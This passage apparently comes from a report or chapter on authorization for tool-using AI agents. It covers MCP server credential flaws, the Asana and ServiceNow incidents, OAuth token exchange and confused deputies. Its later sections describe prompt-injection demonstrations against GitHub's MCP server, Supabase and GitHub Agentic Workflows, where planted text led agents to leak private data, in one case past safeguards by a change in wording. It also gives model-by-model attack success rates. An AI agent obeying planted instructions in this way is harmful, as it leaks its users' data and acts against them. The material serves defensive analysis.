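Excess authority was common long before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. This is partly because a missing permission immediately causes an error that someone has to fix before work can continue, while an unnecessary one can go unnoticed for years.

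Microsoft describes two ways that agents end up with more access than they need. A team may grant an administrator's role to get a pilot working and never narrow it. Or an agent starts with read access, then somebody asks it to fix the problems it finds, and the team grants a broader role than the new job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that agents are valuable because they can be used flexibly, which tempts developers to grant broad credentials at the start. An expiry date on the pilot's role would help, because somebody would then have to justify keeping it.

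Static keys are also convenient because a developer can paste one into a settings file and the server works. OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens, requires a separate authorization step. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. The security organization OWASP lists hardcoded credentials and long-lived tokens among the main risks of MCP, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026).

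A new, narrow account gives little protection if the server can still read the old credential. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,237 used system functions, such as starting other programs, and 613 used file-handling functions. Many applications need these functions for legitimate work, but MCP servers often run on a user's own machine with high privileges and little isolation. A reporting server with a read-only database account might therefore still be able to open a file containing the administrator's password. After switching the server to the new account, the engineer should remove the old connection string from that machine and change the password if it has ever been in a shared repository.

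## Keeping track of whose request it is

A narrow credential limits what a request can do but doesn't show who made it. Suppose the retailer gives its order wrapper an account that can only look up orders and start returns. Dana's whole team uses the wrapper, and so does an agent that the warehouse runs overnight. A manager then finds forty returns that no customer asked for. For each one, the order system's log gives only the wrapper's name, an order number and a time, so the manager can't tell whether Dana's agent, the warehouse's agent or a program that should never have had access to the wrapper started the returns.

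As with Dana's lookup, the order system received only this. An ordinary web application tracks who has logged in and can check every request against that person's permissions. A wrapper that serves several people or agents has to do the same, but many don't.

### No check, one check or a check for each caller

Huang and colleagues found three designs in the code of MCP servers. In one, the server doesn't check who is calling, so any program that can reach it can use its tools. The server attaches its own credential to every request it receives.

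Many servers check a user's identity once and then reuse the result. For example, suppose Dana's supervisor signs in when the wrapper starts on Monday, and the wrapper stores her token. When the warehouse agent calls on Tuesday, the wrapper uses the same token. The order system records the supervisor's name against a request she knows nothing about. This may mislead an investigator more than a log with no personal name.

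Fewer servers check each caller separately. On those servers, the warehouse agent has to prove its own identity, and Monday's login doesn't give it access.

Huang and colleagues call the failure in the first two designs caller identity confusion. The server already holds a valid login and will use it for anyone, so an outsider doesn't need to steal a password. Their examples include servers for the messaging service Slack that log in at start-up with a powerful token. Any program that can call such a server can read and post messages through it, and Slack cannot distinguish those requests from legitimate ones.

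### How many servers confuse their callers

To measure the problem, the researchers collected 6,137 server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. About 85% had 50 or fewer stars on GitHub, so most were little known.

They then built a program, MCPAuthChecker, to examine the code. It finds where a tool call starts to run and follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service, looking for an authorization check along the way. Even if the code has a check, it may rely on a result stored for an earlier caller, so in unclear cases the program also runs the server and calls the tool to see whether the call succeeds.

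The researchers tested MCPAuthChecker on 100 randomly chosen projects. It detected 92.3% of the authorization checks in the Python projects and 90.1% in the others, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. When it misses a check, a safe server can look unsafe, so the final count may be somewhat too high.

MCPAuthChecker flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4% of the collection, for missing, cached or reused authorization. But the published breakdown lists only 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Among the 5,400 servers that do have a classification, the insecure share is 52.7%. Adding up the breakdown by category gives these totals:

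| Problem | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| A check during use that relies on stored state or covers only some calls | 1,639 |

Some servers appear in more than one row, so the rows add up to more than 2,846. The rarest case is the clear-cut one, in which a single login serves everyone afterwards. The largest group is the hardest to interpret because it mixes reused logins with checks that are merely incomplete. The last two rows cover at most 1,881 servers, about 35% of those classified, although Huang and colleagues write in their summary that most servers rely on persistent authorization.

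Popularity was no guarantee of safety. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars, only 23 counted as secure.

The researchers also examined 87 widely used MCP projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an outsider run commands on the server. For two, the developers replied that someone had already reported similar flaws, which had entries in the public vulnerability register. A third project had fixed the flaw in its latest release. The other five were still in private disclosure, though one maintainer had confirmed the problem and worked with the researchers on a fix. Four of the eight therefore have some confirmation from outside the research team. This supports the finding that popular projects can lack basic checks, but it is little help in judging whether the 46.4% figure is accurate.

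### Servers with only one user

A server with a single possible caller doesn't need to tell callers apart. Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run on one person's computer, where the host starts the server and exchanges messages with it over stdio, the standard channels between a program and the one that launched it. Other programs can't normally send messages over those channels. Under MCP, implementations that use stdio should not follow the protocol's authorization rules and should take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings they receive at launch.

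MCPAuthChecker ran these local servers through a proxy that made them callable like remote ones, so a server that reasonably trusted its only user could fail the test. The results don't separate local servers from remote ones, so it's unclear how many of the 2,846 this affected. The researchers also didn't test any deployed systems. Their figure is a rough estimate of how many published servers would be unsafe to share, and the proportion that outsiders can exploit today is probably lower.

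Local servers don't always stay local, though. An engineer may write one for herself and then put it on the company network when a colleague asks to use it. Anyone who can reach the server can then act through her stored login, even though the code hasn't changed. A server on a laptop can have the same problem if it listens on a network port instead of using stdio, because other programs on the laptop may be able to call it. Model Context Protocol advises developers to require a token or otherwise restrict access to a server set up this way.

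### Asana's month of mixed-up data

Asana, a project management software company, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers search and update their Asana data through AI applications. On 4 June, Asana discovered that a bug in the server could expose one customer's data to another customer's users.

The security company Nudge Security lists tasks, project details, team information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. The exposure was limited to data within the permissions of the person using the MCP server, and Asana estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers. No outsider had broken in. The bug appears to have been present from launch and to have lasted about five weeks, according to a timeline from UpGuard, another security company.

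Asana took the server offline as soon as it found the bug, and it corrected the code. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which preserves the company's status messages, shows that Asana described the shutdown on 5 June as maintenance and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the same day it notified potentially affected customers. For those eleven days, customers who relied on the status page had no reason to look for a leak. The server came back on 17 June.

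Lyons reported for The Register that Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error. The server may have reused one customer's login for another, or it may have stored one customer's results and returned them to another. If it reused a login, a separate token for each user would have helped. If it returned stored results, the second customer's request might never have reached the backend, and the backend's checks would then have made no difference.

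A wrapper that stores results has to keep track of whose they are. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has required servers to mark the lists and documents they return as public or private, which determines whether shared intermediaries may store them. The requirement doesn't cover the results of ordinary tool calls, such as a search for a customer's tasks.

It is also unclear how much data anyone saw. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes a month-long leak, but the notices that UpGuard quotes refer to potential exposure. Asana offered each company a list of its users whose data others might have read, but such a list doesn't show who read what.

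### ServiceNow's agents on an older chat system

Asana's server returned data to the wrong customer. ServiceNow's platform, which large companies use for IT requests and other internal work, could attach the wrong person's name to a request.

ServiceNow had a chatbot called Virtual Agent that followed fixed workflows, such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. An API also let employees use it from outside services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The outside service identified itself with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow then matched the person chatting to a ServiceNow account.

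ServiceNow later connected its AI agents to this API. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that the new connections used the same secret at every customer and matched people to accounts by email address alone. Anyone with the secret could therefore act as any user whose email address they knew, without a password or a second login step.

AppOmni considered these faults a fairly small risk as long as the caller could reach only the old chatbot. An impostor might have sent support staff a misleading message in someone else's name. But the API could also start AI agents, including agents that no administrator had made available in a chat channel. One example agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table. In a demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and used this agent to create a new account with full administrative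 rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but Costello could give it while still impersonating the administrator.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. By 30 October, ServiceNow had replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent on most of the systems it hosts. It also supplied patches to customers who run their own systems. The flaw became public in January 2026. The CVE Program's public vulnerability register entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

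The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and the US government's cybersecurity agency also recorded no exploitation. That is somewhat reassuring, but an intruder's actions would have run under the impersonated user's account and could have looked like that user's own. The number of customers with the vulnerable connections switched on is unknown. AppOmni says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected products, but some of them may not have had the vulnerable versions. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow systems, so its claim that the flaw is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far deserves some caution. But its technical account agrees with ServiceNow's own description, in which an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do.

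The affected API was not an MCP server, but the same mistake could easily occur in one. A wrapper might take the user's email address as a tool input and record it with every action. Each request in the log would then have a name, but that name would be whatever the caller or the model had written. A trustworthy name has to come from a login that the wrapper can verify.

### Tokens for one named service

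A wrapper can use OAuth tokens to verify who is calling. Dana signs in through the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. Her host requests a token for the order wrapper, and the authorization server lists the wrapper in the token as its audience, the service entitled to accept it. The host then sends the token with every request, and the wrapper checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and lists the wrapper as its audience.

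Without the audience check, a token for one service might work at another. Suppose Dana also uses a weather server, and someone breaks into it and copies her token. If the order wrapper accepted any token from the company's authorization server, the thief could look up orders as Dana. With the check, the order wrapper rejects the token because it was issued for the weather server.

Besides the audience check, the MCP rules require hosts to name the service when they request a token. The rule for hosts dates from June 2025, but WorkOS (2026), which sells login software to developers, says that many implementations still omit both steps. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the protection also requires an authorization server that supports binding a token to an audience.

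The audience check tells the wrapper that Dana is calling. The order system behind it still needs to find out.

### Why the wrapper can't pass on Dana's token

The simplest solution would be for the wrapper to forward Dana's token to the order system, so that the request arrives under her name. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it.

Passthrough works only if the order system accepts a token that the authorization server issued for a different service. A thief who stole Dana's wrapper token could then use it directly at the order system, bypassing any limits in the wrapper, such as a cap of ten returns an hour.

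Passthrough also makes the logs misleading. Model Context Protocol warns that the backend's records may show requests coming from a source other than the server that forwarded them. The logs would show Dana using the order system herself, and an investigator might never learn that a wrapper and an agent were involved.

The ban doesn't require the wrapper's separate backend credential to represent the user. A wrapper can comply by using one shared account for everybody, and the retailer would again have forty returns with no person's name on them. Compliance with the MCP rules therefore doesn't show that the backend can identify users.

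### Exchanging one token for another

A wrapper can preserve Dana's identity without forwarding her token by using token exchange, an existing OAuth standard. For one order lookup, the process would be:

1. Dana's host sends the tool call to the wrapper, along with a token that names Dana as the user and the wrapper as the audience.
2. The wrapper checks the token, then sends it to the authorization server with proof of the wrapper's own identity. It asks for a token for the order system.
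3. The authorization server decides whether this wrapper may act for Dana there. If so, it issues a new token, which can carry fewer permissions than the original.
4. The wrapper sends the new token to the order system, which can apply Dana's own permissions and record both names.

The new token can contain an "act" field, short for actor, which names the party acting for the user. Here the user is Dana and the actor is the wrapper. The standard also allows a chain of actors, so the token could list the agent as well. What the order system can see depends on the design:

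| Credential sent to the order system | User | Wrapper | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrapper's shared key | No | Yes | No |
| Dana's own token, passed straight through | Yes | No | At most the host application |
| An exchanged token with the wrapper as actor | Yes | Yes | No |
| An exchanged token with the wrapper and agent as actors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these designs shows Dana's reason for asking, so a delivery note that misleads her agent could still lead it to make a harmful request in her name. But token exchange limits the damage to what Dana is allowed to do, if the order system enforces her permissions.

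Old backends are often the main obstacle. The order system may recognize only a few service accounts and have no record of Dana or her role. The retailer would then have to change the order system or make the wrapper check Dana's permissions and keep its own log. Changing the wrapper is usually easier, but every backend request will still come from the shared account, so a bug in the wrapper can again let one person use another's access.

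A shared read-only account may be good enough for a reporting server that shows every manager the same sales totals. Token exchange is easier to justify when users have different permissions or when the agent can change data.

### Letting the company's login system decide

MCP also has an optional extension that uses token exchange at an earlier point, between the host and the server. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the project has promoted the extension to stable. It replaces the separate consent screens for each server with a single sign-in through the company's identity provider, which employees already use to log in to work applications.

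Under Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Dana signs in to her host, which receives a signed statement of her identity from the identity provider. When she needs the order wrapper, the host sends this statement back to the provider. The provider checks company policy, such as whether support staff may use that wrapper, and returns a second signed statement. The host presents this one to the wrapper's authorization server, which checks it and issues the access token. If policy doesn't allow Dana to use the wrapper, the host never gets a token for it.

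A company can therefore control access in one place and remove it when an employee leaves. But the extension is off by default, and both the host and the server have to support it. It also only governs access to the MCP server, so it doesn't determine which credential the wrapper uses for the order system.

The receiving service still has to match the employee to an existing account. The Model Context Protocol recommends using a stable identifier, with the email address as a fallback for older accounts. Unlike in the ServiceNow case, the company's identity provider signs the statement that contains this address. Matching by email still carries a risk, because a company may give a former employee's address to someone new, who could then be matched to the former employee's account.

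### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

The version of MCP released in July 2026 has strict rules for tokens but lets developers decide whether to use tokens at all:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authorizing callers | Optional |
| Following the authorization rules over stdio | Advised against; credentials come from the environment |
| Sending a token with every HTTP request | Required if the server uses authorization |
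| Naming the intended server when requesting a token | Required if the server uses authorization |
| Checking that a token is meant for this server | Required if the server uses authorization |
| Passing the host's token to the backend | Forbidden |
| Naming the user in the backend's token | No stated requirement |
| Issuing tokens that expire quickly | Recommended |
| Tying stored data to the user who created it | Recommended |
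| Identifying the host application in each request | Recommended |
| Using the company's identity provider to control access | Optional extension |

The host application's name is weak evidence of whose request it is, because the application supplies the name itself. Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, says that nobody verifies this name and that implementations shouldn't base security decisions on it. The name can help diagnose a fault, but a malicious program could also call itself "support-assistant".

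The July version also removed the protocol's sessions, in which a host connected once and then sent a series of related requests. Each request must now be self-contained, and a server that uses authorization must verify every one, even if the caller logged in earlier. This solves only part of the problem, because the code can still use a single backend credential for all callers after verifying each one.

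This makes some of Huang and colleagues' advice outdated. They recommended creating a session when the host first connects and tying the login to it, but new servers no longer have that opening step. Their sample code also accepted a caller whose stated name matched a stored one, so another program could impersonate that caller by giving the same name. Under the current rules, a server should take the user's identity from the verified token and store any continuing work, such as a half-finished return, under that identity.

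Huang and colleagues don't regard caller identity confusion as a flaw in the MCP specification, because developers decide how their servers store and reuse authorization. That is fair, but the specification allows those decisions by making authorization optional. Anyone reviewing a server has to check how it handles authorization, since MCP servers can differ in this.

### Naming the agent as well as the user

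The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has not yet settled on a standard way to show that an agent acted for a person. Token exchange offers the "act" field for this, but services can use it differently. McGuinness (2026) proposed common rules for the field in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF.

Part of the difficulty is that many access tokens contain a "sub" (subject) field, which McGuinness points out may refer to the person who gave permission, a program acting on its own or an agent acting for someone. If one company uses it for the person and another for the agent, a token that passes between them can produce a misleading log even though both companies follow the standard. McGuinness also notes that the type of statement used by MCP's enterprise extension doesn't require a common format for naming the actor, so the agent's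 name can be lost at that step.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed a more direct approach, in which the consent screen would name the agent, the agent would prove its identity when collecting the token, and the token would name the user, the host application and the agent. WorkOS expected these ideas to last even though the IETF's OAuth group hadn't adopted the draft. The draft expired in February 2026 without a newer version.

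In July, Kasselman et al. (2026) published a draft that uses OAuth both for agents acting for a user and for agents with their own authority. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a draft from the same month, combines several OAuth extensions to include evidence of the user's consent and to cover chains in which one agent passes work to another. In an August draft, Kumar (2026) proposed using token exchange to reduce an agent's permissions each time it delegates a task.

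Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so these proposals show interest in the problem, not agreement on a solution. The retailer doesn't have to wait for a standard if it controls the wrapper, the order system and the authorization server. It can decide that "sub" always means the employee and "act" always lists the wrapper and the agent. The lack of a standard is a bigger problem when an agent reaches another company's system, because that company may ignore the agent's name or record the agent as the user.

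### What the log has to show

Tracing a return to Dana's token only partly establishes who authorized it. Dana may have given the agent permission three months ago to start returns, and never asked for this one. According to NHI Mgmt Group, which studies the identities of software and agents, OAuth can show that a user or service obtained a token, but it doesn't reliably prove which agent performed an action.

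The records therefore need to separate the person, the agent, the permission and the particular request. For a return on order 48213, they might contain:

| Record | Best source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The verified token | Dana |
| Agent | A credential belonging to that agent | Support assistant |
| Wrapper and backend account | The backend's own log | Order wrapper, returns account |
| Action and result | The wrapper and the backend | Return started for order 48213 |
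| Reason the system allowed it | The permission check | Support staff may start returns |
| Approval of this action, if any | The host or approval system | Dana approved it at 10:42 |
| Request behind the action | The host's conversation history | Link to Dana's message |

No single system has all of this, because Dana's message stays with the host. A shared identifier can connect the separate logs, and the July version of MCP documents a common format for sending one with each request. That version also puts the tool's name in a separate part of the message. According to Model Context Protocol, this lets a gateway, a checkpoint between the host and the server, make authorization decisions without reading the whole request. The gateway could also record the tool's name next to the verified user.

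The shared identifier only helps find related records. It doesn't prove who sent the request, because a caller could invent or copy one. The names of the user and the agent should come from credentials. An explanation the model writes afterwards can't replace Dana's original message.

Detailed logs also create risks. Conversations with a support desk contain customers' personal information, so the order system's log should link to the message rather than copy it. The link is useful only if the host keeps the message long enough for someone to investigate. The logs also shouldn't contain the tokens themselves, since anyone who can read the logs could then use any token that hasn't expired.

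The retailer can test its records before something goes wrong. It can pick a return that an agent started last week and, using only the logs, try to find the employee's request, the agent that handled it and the rule that allowed it. If the logs identify only the wrapper, the company won't be able to trace the next batch of unexplained returns either.

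## The confused deputy: when valid authority serves the wrong party

Suppose the retailer has fixed its logs and can now trace an odd refund through every step. Dana signed in, her agent made the call, the wrapper exchanged her token correctly, and the order system confirmed that support staff may issue refunds. But Dana never asked for this refund. Her agent issued it after reading an instruction that a customer had planted in a delivery note.

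The agent in this story is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority misleads into using it on their behalf. Both the problem and its best-known remedy are much older than language models.

### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

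The compiler kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A customer gave the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

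Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in its own directory, because someone with proper access might want output there. A special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files unprotected, and programmers would have had to update the check whenever the directory changed. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

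Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the customer's permission for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it couldn't specify which permission the operating system should apply to each.

Later writers call the compiler's own permission ambient authority, a term that Agent Communications Vault's summary of the paper uses. Ambient authority applies automatically to whatever a program tries to do, without the program having to select it. A wrapper's shared backend key works the same way. The agent supplies an order number, the key opens every order, and the order system never checks whether the number and the key belong together. GNU's short reference entry *confused deputy* traces the problem to this separation between naming a thing and having permission to use it.

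### Permission that travels with the request

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify something and permit their holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the chosen file instead of typing its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

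The retailer could do something similar. When Dana takes a call about order 48213, the order system could give her agent a token that works only for that order. If a delivery note mentions another order, the agent can read the number but can't open the order. A token carrying all of Dana's permissions would probably let the agent open thousands of orders.

Hardy expected capabilities to take up most of a system's storage, but his capability-based systems were smaller than comparable ones because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. That benefit came from building on capabilities from the start, and he warned that systems that added them to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. A wrapper is almost always added to an old system, so the retailer would probably have to maintain its existing permission checks alongside the new tokens.

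Hardy's compiler always distinguished statistics from debugging output in its code and lacked only a way to express the difference, whereas an agent's language model can be wrong about what the task is. If the token for order 48213 permits refunds, a note attached to that order can still lead the agent to issue one. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for agents that pass work to other agents, therefore ties each capability to a purpose and a set of permitted destinations as well as a holder.

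### Two problems with one name

MCP's documentation on confused deputies mostly covers a different problem, which concerns consent. It arises when a wrapper connects several host applications to another company's service.

Suppose a wrapper gives agents access to the API of the retailer's courier. The wrapper has one fixed identity in the courier's login system, whichever host is calling. When Dana first connects her assistant, the courier asks for her consent, and her browser stores a cookie recording it. Later, a program Dana has never heard of registers with the wrapper, and its owner gets her to open a login link. The login system recognizes the wrapper's identity and the cookie, so it skips the consent step. Unless the wrapper itself requires Dana's approval, the unknown program can gain access to the courier's system in her name.

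A fixed identity is common because few login systems let new applications register themselves. AuthZed's *MCP and OAuth 2.1* cites Obsidian Security's finding that only 4% of authorization servers support this, which pushes teams towards wrappers that register on everyone's behalf. The Model Context Protocol deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, but a wrapper that still supports it can have the problem.

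To prevent this, the same rules require the wrapper to record which programs each user has approved and to check that record before sending anyone to the outside service. Its consent page must name the program, list the permissions it requests and show the address that will receive the token. The wrapper must reject any login request whose address doesn't exactly match the registered one. A tester can confirm all of this by connecting a second program and seeing whether the wrapper prompts the user for consent again.

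None of these checks would have stopped Dana's odd refund. Her token was genuine, she had approved the host, and the wrapper was the token's intended audience. The customer's text arrived after the login, in data the agent was supposed to read. A token proves identity, as AuthZed notes, but can't limit what an authenticated agent does with its access.

| | Reused consent | Steered agent |
|---|---|---|
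| What goes wrong | A login system applies old consent to a new program | A model treats an outsider's text as an instruction |
| What the outsider gains | Access for a program the user never approved | An action or a leak through the user's own agent |
| Would correct login and consent stop it? | Yes, if the wrapper asks about each program | No |
| Where to put the check | In the wrapper's login process | On the agent's actions, its access and the movement of data |

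The servers that reuse one caller's login for another are also confused deputies, though no planted text is involved. When a vendor says its server is protected against confused deputy attacks, a reviewer should ask which kind of attack the vendor means, because a server can follow every MCP consent rule and still leave agents open to planted text.

### GitHub's server, May 2025

The best-known demonstrations of a steered agent involved MCP servers from GitHub and the database company Supabase. In both cases, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves, and no customer lost data.

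Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described an agent running Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop application. GitHub's official MCP server connected the agent to an account with several private repositories and one public repository, where anyone could file an issue (a bug report or request). The researchers planted an instruction in a public issue. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one. The published details included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

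By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose to allow every call. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in GitHub's code, so the researchers concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem through its server alone. Invariant Labs sells software for monitoring and restricting agents, so it has a reason to stress this conclusion. But Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the proof of concept didn't rely on a bug in the server.

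Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, found no official response from GitHub, either to the demonstration or to a report in August 2025 from someone who had reproduced it. But GitHub strengthened the server over the following months. In August, it introduced scanning for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scanning could stop an agent from publishing a password, but it wouldn't recognize a salary or a plan to move house as a secret.

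In December 2025, GitHub added a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. This prevents outsiders from giving the model instructions that a human reader wouldn't see, but visible instructions still reach it.

The same release introduced lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it withholds text written by anyone without push access, which is permission to change the code directly. With it on, the agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration would never have received a stranger's issue. But the mode would also withhold bug reports from the public when a project wants an agent to sort them. When someone first proposed such a filter in 2025, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it interesting but crude, because it would probably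 remove many useful contributions.

Lockdown mode has also had bugs. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026), when several people shared one copy of the server, versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 checked authors' access with the credentials of whoever had logged in first. A defense against planted text was therefore confusing one caller with another. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that a wrong result from this check could let an outsider's text reach the model, and that the protection broke for everyone if the first user's token expired. The security company Aikido lists a separate authorization fault in the mode, which GitHub fixed in version 1.0.3. The protection therefore depends on the server's version as well as the setting.

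### Supabase's server, mid-2025

Supabase hosts databases for application developers. In a demonstration by the company General Analysis, a developer asks an agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains that the agent connected through an account called service_role. This account bypasses any rules developers have set in Supabase for which rows of a table each user may read.

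The tickets contained customer messages, one of which held planted instructions. The agent read private data from elsewhere in the database and wrote it into a text field where the attacker, posing as a customer, could see it. The data left through the database itself, so the agent did not need to send an email or make a web request.

Supabase replied in September 2025, in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, that it had received no report of a customer losing data this way and that MCP doesn't bypass its row rules. The second point is true of accounts that are subject to the rules. But Supabase also acknowledged that a server may run with higher privileges. The server in the demonstration did, so the rules wouldn't have helped there.

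Supabase acknowledged in its reply that its defenses had reduced the risk without eliminating it. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions in the results, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with a second model to detect dangerous content. The company now advises developers never to connect agents to production data, meaning the live data of real customers, and to use test databases or anonymized copies instead.

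That is good advice for someone writing an application, the use Supabase had in mind, but it doesn't help Dana, whose agent is useless without real orders.

By July 2026, Supabase also ran a hosted version of its server. Supabase recommends two settings, one that makes the agent's access read-only and one that limits it to a single project. Connection addresses copied from its dashboard include both settings, but the shortest example in its setup instructions includes neither. Without the project setting, the server can reach every project in the organization. Read-only mode would have blocked the route used in the demonstration, because the agent couldn't have written to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode. This is reasonable, because the agent may have a tool from another server that can send data out.

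### The same pattern in 2026

Noma Security disclosed a similar demonstration, called GitLost, in July 2026. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in which an agent responds to events in a repository without a person approving each step. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma's test agent could read issues, reply in public comments and read other repositories in the same organization. A request planted in a public issue led the agent to post a file from a private repository in a public comment.

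GitHub had built safeguards against this, but a small change in wording got past them. MCP Directory's *GitLost* adds that the agent reached the repositories through GitHub's own MCP server with a read-only token. The only change it could make was to add a comment. The safeguards limited the kinds of action the agent could take but not what the comment could contain, so the agent could still publish private text in it.

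Several developers objected that Noma had caused the problem by giving the agent a token for private repositories. GitHub's documentation already told users to grant access to as few repositories as possible, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the agent misconfigured in its headline. The objection is a fair defense of GitHub's code. But the evidence on excess authority suggests that granting a broad token is an easy mistake to make, and a company that makes it suffers the same leak whoever is to blame. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma suggested that the documentation warn about sharing keys between repositories, and GitHub had not added the warning when the story appeared.

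### Attempts by real attackers

Criminals have started trying the same thing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

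Planted text on a live website shows that someone attempted an attack, but only a resulting payment or leak shows that the attack worked. Successful attacks are harder to find because the backend receives only a permitted request, and the logs needed to explain that request are often missing. A vendor's statement that nobody has reported a leak is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### Can a model learn to resist?

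David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could fix its compiler by making it specify which authority it was using, but David C argues that a language model has no equivalent fix because it can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. Training it to prefer its user's instructions, or marking outside text as data, only lowers the chance of confusion. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be wrong for the task.

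The demonstrations mostly support him. Invariant Labs misled Claude 4 Opus, a carefully trained model that was new at the time. Supabase's warnings didn't fully work, and GitHub's safeguards failed a year later against a polite request.

Broader tests show large differences between models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports results for 27 models that had tools they could misuse and read planted text presenting a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies might choose for high volumes of work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average. The average for fifteen flagship models was 18.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

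A score of zero is better than David C's argument might suggest, and newer models may do better still, but the score applies to only one set of attacks. In a related comparison, Gemma 3 12B ignored every crude instruction but attempted 57.1% of the forbidden actions when the text tied them to the task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A company that tests its agent only with crude attacks could wrongly conclude that it is safe. It should also repeat the test before switching to a cheaper model, which may be much easier to fool.

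### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The main reply to David C is that, although a model can be misled, ordinary code outside the model can limit what the agent does. He recommends such limits himself, so the disagreement is over how much risk remains with them in place. That depends on where the limits are and how much of the agent's work they cover.

#### Checking the values in each call

Ordinary code can check each tool call before it takes effect. Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorized. If an agent is allowed to change a payout account, the toolkit accepts any account number in the right format.

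Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, adds that check. It verifies that the policy lists the tool, that restricted inputs such as account numbers are on an approved list, and that any payment is within a set limit. Certain actions also need an identifier that prevents accidental repeats. ScopeGate blocks the call if any check fails or causes an error. People must set the policy through a route the model can't influence, because planted text could otherwise change the rules as well as the call.

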